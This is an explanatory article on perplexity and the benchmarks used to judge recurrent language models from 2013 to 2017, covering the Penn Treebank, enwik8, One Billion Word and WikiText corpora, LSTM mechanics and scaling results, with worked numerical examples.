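# Perplexity benchmarks and the scaling of recurrent language models, 2013 to 2017

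## Perplexity and the recurrent language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text so far. Between 2013 and 2017 the most closely watched language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry a summary of it, the state, from one step to the next. Researchers judged them by how well they predicted text held out from training. Most results came from three corpora: the Penn Treebank, about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*; enwik8, 100 million bytes of Wikipedia; and the One Billion Word benchmark. Larger networks steadily improved the scores, and by December 2017 researchers had fitted a power law to the improvement.

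Those gains may or may not have meant more than better prediction. A model could be good at predicting the next word and at nothing else, or predicting well could require so much grammar and general knowledge that a good enough predictor would also be competent at many tasks nobody had built it for. By November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, was arguing in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the new abilities of the company's models had emerged from progress on this one measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic that the measure is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. Researchers from 2013 to 2017 had the same measure and far weaker models, and what they could reasonably conclude depends on what perplexity measures.

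### From probabilities to perplexity

The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its words. By the chain rule of probability, a text of N words has the probability

P(w₁ … wN) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wN | all earlier words)

where the bar means "given". A language model supplies every factor on the right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads "the dog barked loudly" and gives each word the following probability just before the word appears:

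| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Minus log₂ of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | the | 0.20 | 2.32 bits |
| the | dog | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| the dog | barked | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| the dog barked | loudly | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.00001. Such products shrink with every added word, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one, however good the model. Averaging removes the effect of length. The cross-entropy, or loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next:

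H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | all earlier words)

Here the four values add up to about 16.6 bits, an average of 4.15 bits per word, or 2.88 nats with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of this average. Both 2 to the power 4.15 and e to the power 2.88 give 17.8. The same figure can be calculated directly from the probabilities, as the fourth root of 100,000.

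Perplexity is usually explained with a fair die, as in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015). A model with perplexity 30 is as uncertain about each word, on average, as someone about to roll a 30-sided die. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) treats the vocabulary size as an upper bound, but a model that is confident and wrong can have a much higher perplexity, and one that gives probability zero to even a single word in the test text has infinite perplexity. The same paper also describes perplexity as the average number of guesses needed to find the next word, which is imprecise because trying 30 equally likely words one by one would take 15.5 guesses on average.

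Doubling the probability a model gives to a word that occurs lowers the total loss by exactly one bit, whichever word it is. Giving "dog" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01 would have lowered the sentence's perplexity from 17.8 to 15.0, and so would giving "the" 0.40 instead of 0.20. A lower perplexity therefore doesn't show whether a model has improved on common articles and commas or on the rarer words where knowledge of the subject would help.

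### Units and percentages

Models that predict characters use bits per character (BPC), which is the cross-entropy in bits for each character or byte. "The dog barked loudly" has 21 characters with its spaces, so the 16.6 bits above come to 0.79 BPC. BPC can also measure models that predict whole words. In 1992 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues reported 1.75 BPC for such a model in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*.

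Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported both units for the Penn Treebank. The average word in its test set is about 5.6 characters long, so the bits per word are 5.6 times the bits per character, and

perplexity ≈ 2^(5.6 × BPC)

The best network in that experiment scored 1.23 BPC. Multiplying by 5.6 gives 6.89 bits per word, and 2 to the power 6.89 is about 118. Graves's table lists 117 because of rounding. Two decimals of BPC are rather coarse, so the same table lists 1.24 BPC with a perplexity of 124 in one row and 122 in another. The exponent also magnifies small differences. Between the worst and the best of Graves's character models, BPC fell 6%, from 1.32 to 1.24, while perplexity fell 27%, from 167 to 122. The factor 5.6 is the average word length in this test set, so other texts need their own factor.

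The same improvement in a language model gives different percentages in perplexity and in bits. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) lowered perplexity from a baseline of 67.6 to 43.8 by averaging the predictions of several models with tuned weights. That is a fall of 35% in perplexity but only 10% in bits per word, from log₂ 67.6 = 6.08 to log₂ 43.8 = 5.45. The paper reports both percentages for this gain of 0.63 bits per word. The 10% figure means that a compression program using the combined model could store the test text in about a tenth less space than one using the baseline. A given percentage fall in perplexity always saves the same number of bits per word. Halving the perplexity saves one bit per word, whether the score goes from 200 to 100 or from 60 to 30.

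### When two scores are comparable

Two perplexities are comparable if both models predicted the same text, with the same vocabulary and the same treatment of words outside it. The text must be the same because some writing is more predictable than other writing. Graves points out, for example, that the formatting tags in Wikipedia's source files are easier to predict than the prose. A shared vocabulary is just as necessary, and Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), makes it a condition of any comparison.

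The trouble comes from rare words. Word models of the period had a fixed vocabulary, and researchers replaced any word outside it with a single "unknown" token. Suppose the sentence is now "the jackal barked loudly". After "the", the model gives 0.001 to "jackal" and 0.001 to each of 299 other rare nouns, and its remaining probabilities are as before. The perplexity is 31.6. If researchers remove all 300 rare nouns from the vocabulary, the text becomes "the [unknown] barked loudly", and the model gives the unknown token the nouns' combined probability, 0.3. The perplexity drops to 7.6 because the model no longer has to distinguish among the 300 nouns, though it is no better at predicting which one comes next.

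Ueberla (1994) points out in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* that a model with no training text would get a perfect perplexity of 1. Its vocabulary is empty, so every word counts as "unknown", and it predicts "unknown" with certainty. Ueberla also trained a small model on 50,000 words and tested it on a text in which about 14% of the words were new to it. Perplexity was about 260 when a single token stood for all new words, and about 46,000 when the model had to account for new words letter by letter. With the single token, perplexity even got worse as Ueberla added training text, because words that had been scored with the high probability of "unknown" entered the vocabulary and received lower probabilities of their own.

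A rough correction, used in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019), is to divide the probability of the unknown token by the number of different words it stands for. In the jackal example, dividing 0.3 by 300 restores the probability of 0.001 and the perplexity of 31.6. Ueberla had already proposed much the same adjustment. The correction removes the reward for a smaller vocabulary, but it assumes that all the missing words are equally likely, which is never quite true.

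Most benchmark papers avoided the problem, which is serious when vocabularies differ, by using a common vocabulary. The Penn Treebank vocabulary had 10,000 entries. The One Billion Word vocabulary had 793,471, and only 0.28% of the test words fell outside it. Even adding 20 bits to the loss for each of those words would raise the average by less than 0.06 bits per word and the perplexity by about 4%, so the unknown-word token has only a minor effect within this benchmark.

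Smaller conventions also affect perplexity. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues counted the end of each sentence as one more symbol to predict, as Graves did. If the model in the first example gives the end of the sentence a probability of 0.5, "the dog barked loudly" requires five predictions instead of four, and the perplexity drops from 17.8 to 11.5. Some results also rely on dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps adjusting its weights on test text it has already predicted. This lowered the perplexity of Graves's best word model from 126 to 117. The practice is legitimate as long as the model sees the test text only once, but the resulting score is not comparable with one from a model with fixed weights.

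Later models split text into word fragments, called tokens, and each developer chooses its own set. *Paloma* (2023), an evaluation suite for such models, imposes one vocabulary where it can and otherwise uses bits per byte, which gives every model the same denominator. Bits per byte is still imperfect, because a model may spread probability over several ways of splitting the same word while the metric counts only one of them. Comparing models from different companies is harder still because developers test on different datasets, as Pachocki concedes in remarks reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Researchers largely avoided that difficulty from 2013 to 2017 because they shared public corpora.

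### Prediction from counts

Recurrent networks had to beat the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with questions people asked a restaurant guide. "I" occurs 2,533 times in them and is followed by "want" 827 times, so a model that uses only the previous word gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or 0.33, after "I". Longer sequences predict better. On *Wall Street Journal* text, perplexity fell from 962 for a model that ignored context to 170 for one that used the previous word and 109 for one that used the previous two.

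However, a training text contains very few of the possible word sequences. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words in total and 29,066 different words, which allows about 844 million pairs and some 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. Plain counts would give every unseen sequence a probability of zero, even though many are good English. Smoothing moves some probability from sequences in the training text to sequences outside it. The Kneser-Ney method subtracts a fixed amount from every count and uses the freed probability to mix in a prediction from a shorter context. That prediction depends on how many different words a given word has followed, rather than how often it occurred. "Francisco" may be frequent, but it follows hardly anything except "San", so it is a poor guess after other words.

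The standard baseline was the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, a model of five-word sequences. Its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 141, according to figures that Graves took from the thesis of Tomas Mikolov, an early builder of recurrent language models. On the One Billion Word benchmark, it reached 67.6 with 1.1 billion stored sequences, but its perplexity rose to 243.2 when Chelba and colleagues cut the number of sequences to 15 million.

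### One step of a recurrent network

In place of a table, a recurrent network has a fixed set of weights, which it applies again at every word. Graves's word model for the Penn Treebank had a single layer of 1,000 units. It received each word as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the position of the current word and 0 everywhere else. Call this list xₜ, where t counts the steps. In the simplest recurrent network the new state hₜ depends on the current word and on the previous state:

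hₜ = σ(Wxh·xₜ + Whh·hₜ₋₁ + bh)

Each W is a grid of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since hₜ₋₁ contains traces of all the earlier words, the state depends on the whole text so far. In practice these traces fade because the network mixes and compresses the old state at every step, an effect Graves calls "amnesia".

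Long short-term memory (LSTM) gives each unit a separate memory cell, c, and gates that control it. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997 with an input gate and an output gate, and Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 2000. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever passes through it. In the version that Graves used, the input gate sets how much new material enters the cell:

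iₜ = σ(Wxi·xₜ + Whi·hₜ₋₁ + Wci·cₜ₋₁ + bi)

The forget gate has the same form with its own weights, and sets how much of the old content stays:

fₜ = σ(Wxf·xₜ + Whf·hₜ₋₁ + Wcf·cₜ₋₁ + bf)

The new content of the cell is the part of the old content that the forget gate lets through, plus the new material that the input gate lets in:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × tanh(Wxc·xₜ + Whc·hₜ₋₁ + bc)

Here tanh is a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Finally the output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the state, which is all that the output layer sees:

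oₜ = σ(Wxo·xₜ + Who·hₜ₋₁ + Wco·cₜ + bo)

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

If a unit's cell holds 0.80, its forget gate is at 0.9, its input gate is at 0.5 and the new material is −0.40, the cell moves to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.5 × (−0.40) = 0.52. With the output gate at 0.6, the unit contributes 0.6 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.29, to the state. The addition is the important step because it carries over old content, scaled by the forget gate. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 still holds 37% of its content after 100 steps, while at 0.9 almost nothing is left. Because the gates depend on the text, the network can learn to keep some things and drop others.

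To predict, the network computes a score z for every word in the vocabulary from the state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(next word is k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a three-word vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The denominator sums over the entire vocabulary, so each prediction takes a lot of arithmetic when the vocabulary has 793,471 words.

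A larger vocabulary also adds parameters to a network without enlarging its state. Graves's word model and character model both had 1,000 units, but the word model had about 54 million weights and the character model about 4.3 million. The state-to-state connections account for 4 million weights in each. In the word model, another 40 million connect the 10,000 possible inputs to the cells and gates, and 10 million connect the state to the 10,000 outputs. The character model needs very few of these input and output weights because it has only 49 symbols.

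### Training, and how far back the state can reach

Training lowers the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. Its derivative with respect to each word's score is that word's predicted probability, minus 1 if the word occurred. In the three-word example, if the third word occurs, the derivatives are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the third word's score and lowers the others, most of all the first. Backpropagation through time then carries the correction back through the gates and cells to every weight that contributed, and through earlier steps, since the current state came from earlier states.

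Sending corrections back through an entire corpus would be far too slow, so researchers use truncated backpropagation. The network reads a short stretch of text, sends the corrections back only to the start of that stretch, updates its weights and reads on. Jozefowicz and colleagues used stretches of 20 words, and Graves used stretches of 100 bytes for Wikipedia. Repeated multiplication can also make the derivatives extremely large, so both limited their size, which is called gradient clipping.

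Truncation limits how far back the corrections reach, but the network's memory can extend further. Graves carried the state over from one stretch to the next and cleared it only after every 100 stretches, which gave the network access to up to 10,000 earlier characters. Jozefowicz and colleagues never cleared it. However, no correction directly teaches the network to store something in one stretch for use in a later one. It has to learn to retain information over short distances and then keep retaining it over longer ones. Graves cites earlier work in which truncation did not impair the learning of long-range dependencies.

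An n-gram model cannot extend its context in a comparable way, because it relies on counts. With the One Billion Word vocabulary there are about 4 × 10²³ possible four-word contexts, and a training text of some 800 million words can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Each further word of context multiplies the number of possibilities by 793,471. A recurrent network uses the same weights however long the text is, so a longer context adds no parameters. It also does not need an exact match. An n-gram model that has counted what follows "the dog barked" must fall back on a shorter context to apply those counts to "the jackal barked", while a recurrent network can reach similar states after both phrases and make similar predictions. Graves describes this as interpolation between training examples.

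In practice, a recurrent network's memory is limited because its state has a fixed size and cannot hold a long passage without loss. The state of Graves's word model consisted of 1,000 cell values and 1,000 output values. The benefit of memory also depends on the text. Chelba and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the One Billion Word benchmark, so a network that remembered the previous sentence perfectly would have gained almost nothing by it.

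## The three benchmark texts and what each can measure

The three benchmark texts differ in more than sentence order. A model lowers its loss by predicting whatever a text contains, so the choice and preparation of the text determine which improvements can affect the score.

| | Penn Treebank | enwik8 | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Wikipedia source files | News from the web |
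| Unit to predict | Word (or character) | Byte | Word |
| Training text | 929,590 words | 90 million bytes | About 0.8 billion words |
| Test text | 82,431 words | 5 million bytes | 159,658 words |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 205 byte values | 793,471 words |
| Unknown words in the test text | 5.8% | None | 0.28% |
| Order of sentences | Original | Original | Random |

### Penn Treebank

Mitchell Marcus, Beatrice Santorini and Mary Ann Marcinkiewicz published the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated for grammar, in 1993. Language modelers ignored the annotations and used only the words of its *Wall Street Journal* articles, in a version that Mikolov and colleagues had prepared by 2010. Mikolov's group changed all letters to lower case, all numbers to "N" and all line breaks to an end-of-sentence token, and removed punctuation. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and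 replaced the rest with an unknown-word token. "In 1988, the company sold 40 trucks to Peru." would become "in N the company sold N trucks to peru" if all its words were among the 10,000.

A model tested on this version never has to predict a comma, a capital letter or the size of a number. Many rare words are also replaced by an unknown-word token. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* reports that this token makes up 5.8% of the test words, about twenty times its share in the One Billion Word benchmark. The penalty of 20 bits per unknown word, which adds about 4% to a One Billion Word perplexity, would more than double a Penn Treebank one. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) calls the corpus unrealistic partly because it leaves out many rare words, when many applications depend on rare words such as names.

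The 10,000-word limit makes even less sense in the character version of the corpus, on which Graves reported bits per character. A model that predicts characters can spell any word, so it needs no unknown-word token, but Mikolov's group left the token in, written as `<unk>`. Angle brackets occur nowhere else in the corpus, so after the opening bracket a good model can predict the next four characters with near certainty. Such characters make up about 4% of the test text. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, also found that a model trained on this version was far more confident about where words end than one trained on enwik8, because so few spellings are possible. They advised against using the character version as a benchmark, although they had set a record on it.

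The Penn Treebank's small size is the more serious problem for anyone interested in larger networks. The training text contains 81% of the two-word sequences in the test text, but only 42% of the three-word sequences and 8.6% of the five-word sequences. Graves's word network had about 58 weights for every word of training text. A network like this overfits easily, meaning that its predictions keep improving on the training text while getting worse on other text. Jozefowicz and colleagues call overfitting the main characteristic of the Penn Treebank task. They add that many ideas that work on small corpora don't improve results on larger ones.

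The standard remedy was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network memorizes less. Merity, Keskar and Socher trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings and estimated which settings best explained the differences in perplexity. They used a fast network related to the LSTM and WikiText-2, a corpus about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. Three kinds of dropout mattered most, while the number and size of layers mattered relatively little. Results on the Penn Treebank were similar. The comparison somewhat favors dropout, because dropout rates ranged from 0 to 100% while layer sizes ranged only from 100 to 500 units. Still, the result fits the findings of Graves and of Jozefowicz and colleagues.

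Progress on the Penn Treebank therefore mostly reflects better ways of learning from a million words. This progress is valuable where text is scarce, but it is poor evidence of what a larger network could learn from a thousand times as much text.

### enwik8

enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of the English Wikipedia's source files as they stood on March 3, 2006. Marcus Hutter, Jim Bowery and Matt Mahoney chose it that year for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress the file into as little space as possible. Compression depends on prediction because a good compressor gives short codes to probable bytes. Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs on a file ten times as long, gives the goal as encouraging research in artificial intelligence and language processing.

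The enwik8 file is raw, so each page opens with tags for its title, identification number, time of editing and editor, and the article is full of codes for links, tables and formatting. The file also contains words in Arabic, Chinese and other scripts. It has 205 distinct byte values, and models predict it one byte at a time. Researchers report the results as bits per character, although a character from a non-Latin script usually takes several bytes.

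The usual split uses the first 90 million bytes for training, the next 5 million for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and the last 5 million for testing. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2015) already used this split. Graves had trained on the first 96 million bytes and reported results on the last 4 million, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Hutter Prize results are even less comparable, because a compressor gets no separate training text and the size of the program counts toward the total, but the program can keep learning until the end of the file.

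Mahoney, in *About the Test Data*, shows how much of enwik8 is not ordinary prose. Mahoney wrote a program that keeps only what a reader would see as article text, and recorded the size of the file after each step. Before the program spells out the digits, about 70 million bytes remain. The other 30 million break down as follows:

| Removed material | Millions of bytes |
|---|---|
| Punctuation, foreign scripts and surplus spaces | 5.0 |
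| Templates and tables | 4.5 |
| Codes for special characters | 3.6 |
| Square brackets | 3.2 |
| Page data outside the article | 3.2 |
| Link targets hidden behind other words | 2.9 |
| Links to the same page in other languages | 2.4 |
| Web addresses | 2.2 |
| Other tags, captions' codes and redirects | 2.9 |

A model can therefore improve its score on enwik8 without getting better at English. Some of the material is very easy to predict, such as the rest of a tag after its first letters, while web addresses and identification numbers can be harder than prose. The score is an average, so it doesn't show which parts a model predicts well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 0.8 bits per byte for the 30% and 1.5 for the remaining 70%, and so scores 1.29. Lowering either the 0.8 to 0.6 or the 1.5 to 1.41 would improve the score to 1.23.

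Mahoney's cleaned text gives a rough idea of how large the effect is, because his program reduces enwik8 to only about 74 million bytes. The program also changes capitals to lower case and spells out digits, so that "20" becomes "two zero", which leaves only 27 symbols, the letters a to z and the space. The first 100 million bytes of its output are the corpus text8, which researchers also used as a benchmark and which therefore covers more of Wikipedia than enwik8 does.

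Mahoney compressed both files with 25 programs. One that only counts how often each byte occurs needed 5.07 bits per byte for enwik8 and 4.12 for text8, while the strongest, paq8h, needed 1.41 and 1.40. Raw text is much harder than clean text for a crude predictor but hardly any harder for a good one, so better prediction brings larger gains on the raw file. For example, paq8h improved on ppmd, a good general compressor, by 0.30 bits per byte on enwik8 and 0.21 on text8. Cleaning enwik8 leaves 74 million of its 100 million bytes. If the articles in the two files are about equally predictable, this remaining text accounts for 0.74 × 0.21, or about 0.15, of the 0.30 bits, and the other half came from markup, capitals and the other things that cleaning removes. The share would vary from one pair of programs to another, and Mahoney warns that settings chosen on raw text may have favored the raw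 file. Even so, paq8h compressed text8 to a file 13% smaller than ppmd did, so the improvement was not confined to markup.

Markup also tests a model's memory, because a closing tag or bracket depends on an opening one that may be far back in the text. Graves regards the ability to close brackets and quotation marks correctly as a clear sign of memory. Because enwik8 keeps its articles whole, a model can also use an article's topic to predict its text. Graves's network gained much more from dynamic evaluation on enwik8 than on the Penn Treebank, and Graves suggests this is probably because certain words are much more frequent in some articles than in others. The network also underfitted its training text, so a larger network could still learn more from it, unlike on the Penn Treebank.

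text8 removes the markup, but at a price. It has no punctuation, capitals or numerals, so it is further from ordinary writing than the articles a reader sees on Wikipedia.

### One Billion Word

Chelba and colleagues built the One Billion Word benchmark from English news released by the organizers of WMT11, a 2011 machine-translation workshop. They removed duplicate sentences, which cut the text from about 2.9 billion words to 829,250,940, including the markers at the start and end of each sentence. Without this step, many test sentences would have appeared word for word in the training text. The vocabulary includes every word that occurred at least three times.

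They then shuffled the sentences, divided them into 100 parts and held one part out. They split the held-out part into 50 and used one of these as the test set, reserving the others for later experiments. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, lists 30,301,028 training sentences and 306,688 held-out ones. The average sentence has about 25 words, and the test set of 159,658 words contains roughly 6,000 sentences.

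The corpus was this large mainly because methods had to work on large amounts of text to be useful. N-gram models were hard to displace in speech recognition and machine translation because they were easy to train on huge corpora. Scaling up a new method took a lot of work, which discouraged researchers from trying. Chelba and colleagues saw a billion words as a compromise between the amounts of text used in practice and what an ordinary research group could handle. Anyone who could not handle that much could train on the first part (about 10 million words) or the first ten parts (about 100 million).

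The corpus also had to be free so that others could check results. Orr and Chelba (2014), in *A Billion Words*, complained that researchers tested on texts they chose themselves and prepared them in different ways, which made results very hard to reproduce. Google released the data with the preparation scripts and the probabilities its n-gram models gave each word in ten held-out sets. Other researchers could then see where a new model did better, or average its predictions with the old models' predictions. Jozefowicz and colleagues hoped the benchmark would do for language modeling what ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had done for computer vision.

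Chelba and colleagues would ideally have included material from speech recognition and translation systems, so that researchers could check whether lower perplexity improved those applications. The published benchmark had no such material, so researchers could use it to compare how well models predicted news, but not to check whether better prediction made a model more useful.

The random split also makes the test easier than predicting new articles. If a test sentence comes from a report about an earthquake, each other sentence in that report, and in other newspapers' reports of the same earthquake, had about a 99% chance of landing in the training text. Removing exact duplicates does not prevent this. A model can learn the town's name and the number of victims during training and use them in the test. Large networks can store more of these details, so some of their advantage on this benchmark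 may come from memorizing the news of the period.

The news in the One Billion Word benchmark is now out of date. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by training models of the same design, with 128 million parameters, on 10 gigabytes of text from each of 2013, 2016 and 2020, taken from the public web archive Common Crawl. Models trained on later text had higher perplexity on the benchmark. They conclude that the benchmark penalizes models for having more recent knowledge, and that it should be used only to test how well a model learns one fixed body of text. They also object that it contains abusive sentences without the context that might explain them, so a model gets credit for predicting abuse.

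The direction of the result is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Between 2013 and 2020 the web changed in its style, the kinds of pages it contained and the events it covered, and Ngo and colleagues report no test on a text whose content does not become outdated. The problem hardly affects comparisons from 2013 to 2017, because those models trained on news from the same collection as the test set. It matters when a benchmark result is meant to show general language ability.

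### Context within and beyond the sentence

Chelba and colleagues warned in 2013 that the benchmark was unsuitable for models that use context from earlier sentences. They had little choice, since the sentences in their source were already in random order. In 2017 Chelba, Mohammad Norouzi and Samy Bengio measured how much context networks used on this text, in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*. They compared an ordinary LSTM with one that could see only a fixed number of preceding words. For every prediction the limited network started with an empty state, read those words, predicted the next one and discarded the state. Both networks had 2,048 units per layer. Their perplexities on the One Billion Word benchmark were:

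| Preceding words the network could use | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | 54 | 51 |
| 12 | 49 | 46 |
| All in the sentence | 48 | 43 |

With four words of context, the LSTM was no better than the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, which uses the same four words and has a perplexity of 68. The LSTM's advantage came from words further back, where counts help little. With twelve words, the one-layer network almost matched the full model. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio conclude that the memory of LSTM language models covers about 9 to 13 words.

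This conclusion depends partly on the corpus. In a 25-word sentence, a network limited to the twelve preceding words still has every earlier word of the sentence for the first thirteen predictions. For about half of the text, then, the limited and full networks have the same information and should do about equally well. The gap is larger in the two-layer results, at 46 against 43, or about a tenth of a bit per word. The stronger network may have made more use of distant words, but the limited networks ran with settings chosen for the full one, which could explain some of the difference.

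Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio also cleared the state of a full LSTM at the start of every sentence. Perplexity rose from 84 to 95 on the Penn Treebank, where the sentences are in their original order. On the One Billion Word benchmark, where they are shuffled, it stayed at 43 for the two-layer network and improved from 49 to 48 for the one-layer network, because the previous sentence was unrelated and didn't help prediction. The comparison confirms that, of these two benchmarks, only the much smaller Penn Treebank can test memory across sentences.

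Even on the Penn Treebank, most of the benefit of context came from nearby words. A network limited to twelve words, which could include the end of the previous sentence, reached a perplexity of 87, close to the full network's 84. More distant words could still help. Merity, Xiong and colleagues built a model that could copy any of the last 100 words, and it used a mention 65 words back to predict the name "Rosenthal", which occurs only three times in the training text. In a shuffled corpus, the model would not have had that earlier mention to copy.

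O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, also report that transformers, later networks that access earlier words directly instead of carrying a state, benefit from hundreds to thousands of preceding tokens. Their own experiments used Wikipedia articles. The limit of about a dozen words therefore came from the LSTMs of the period and the texts they were tested on, not from English itself.

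The One Billion Word benchmark remained an exception for these later models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on web pages, on eight language-modeling datasets without further training. It beat the best published results on seven, including the Penn Treebank and enwik8. On One Billion Word its perplexity was 42, about twice the record. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the shuffling and the size of the benchmark's training set. The record holder had trained on hundreds of millions of words of the same kind of news, a far greater advantage than the Penn Treebank's million training words provide.

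### WikiText

Merity and colleagues created WikiText in 2016 to fix the faults of both word-level benchmarks. They took 23,805 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" and 4,790 rated "Featured", and removed the markup and most lists. They kept the articles whole, with their capitals, punctuation and numbers. They replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with an unknown token, as in the One Billion Word benchmark.

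WikiText comes in two sizes. WikiText-2 has 2.1 million training words from 600 articles and a vocabulary of 33,278, about two thirds of which would fall outside the Penn Treebank's limit. WikiText-103 has 103 million training words and a vocabulary of 267,735. The unknown-word token replaces 2.6% of the words in WikiText-2 and 0.4% in WikiText-103. An average article has about 3,600 words, which gives a model far more context than a 25-word sentence from a shuffled corpus.

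The WikiText test set contains only 60 articles, so a few unusual topics can affect the result, and all of it is carefully edited encyclopedia prose. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same test articles, but their perplexities are not comparable because their vocabularies differ. WikiText appeared only in September 2016, so most recurrent-network records from earlier in the decade were on the three older texts.

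## Larger networks on the One Billion Word benchmark

Between 2013 and 2016, the best perplexity of a single model on the One Billion Word benchmark fell from 51.3 to 30.0, and the best perplexity of a combination of models fell from 43.8 to 23.7. Everyone trained on the same 0.8 billion words, so none of the improvement came from more text. Larger networks account for much of it, but the same papers also introduced dropout, longer training and training methods that need less computation, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

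### Recurrent networks with help from counts

Chelba and colleagues trained the first recurrent networks on the benchmark, each alongside a maximum-entropy model, which has a learned weight for each known word sequence found in the nine preceding words. With 256, 512 and 1,024 recurrent units, the combined models reached perplexities of 58.3, 54.5 and 51.3, compared with 67.6 for the Kneser-Ney 5-gram. Each doubling of the recurrent layer lowered perplexity by about 6% and doubled the training time, which reached 240 hours on 24 processors. All three combined models had about 20 billion parameters, because nearly all of them were in the maximum-entropy part.

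The score of 43.8 came from a weighted average of several models' probabilities. The largest network had a weight of 0.61, the 512-unit network 0.13 and the Kneser-Ney model 0.06. Stupid Backoff, a cruder count model, had a weight of 0.20 despite a perplexity of 87.9 on its own. A poor model can improve an average if it predicts well where the others predict badly. Suppose one model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.10 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.10. Each model has a perplexity of 100 on the pair. Averaging the models equally gives each word a probability of 0.0505 and lowers the perplexity to 19.8.

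A model based only on counts of word sequences came close to the best of these networks. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, 2014) describes a model that also counts sequences with gaps. In "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", it can use "brown", two skipped words and "over the lazy" to predict "dog". With 33 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 52.9, only 3% worse than the 1,024-unit network, after a tenth of the training time. Averaging the two models gave 41.3, much better than either model alone. Adding the other available models gave 41.0, which remained the record until 2016.

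### Doubling the recurrent layer

In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015) studied how perplexity depends on network size. They used simple recurrent networks without LSTM gates and trained them on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once. To save computation, the networks predicted only the 64,000 most frequent words, and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model supplied the probabilities of rarer ones. The perplexities below are for the network and the 5-gram model together. The number of state-to-state weights is the square of the number of units.

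| Units | Weights in the network | State-to-state weights | Training time | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.4 million | 0.02 million | 6 hours | 60.8 | |
| 256 | 32.8 million | 0.07 million | 16 hours | 57.3 | −6% |
| 512 | 65.8 million | 0.26 million | 26 hours | 53.2 | −7% |
| 1,024 | 132 million | 1.0 million | 50 hours | 48.9 | −8% |
| 2,048 | 266 million | 4.2 million | 103 hours | 45.2 | −8% |
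| 4,096 | 541 million | 16.8 million | 341 hours | 42.4 | −6% |

Each doubling of network size reduced perplexity by 6% to 8% over a 32-fold range, with no sign of levelling off, but the last doubling more than tripled the training time. The largest network, combined with a 5-gram model, slightly outperformed the combination that had scored 43.8.

Every row of the table includes the same 5-gram, so the table doesn't show how good the networks were alone. *BlackOut* (Ji, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2015) reported scores for similar networks with and without a 5-gram. A network with 2,048 units had a perplexity of 68.3, slightly worse than the 5-gram's 67.6. A mixture of the 5-gram and a network of that size had a perplexity of 47.3, about 30% lower than either model alone.

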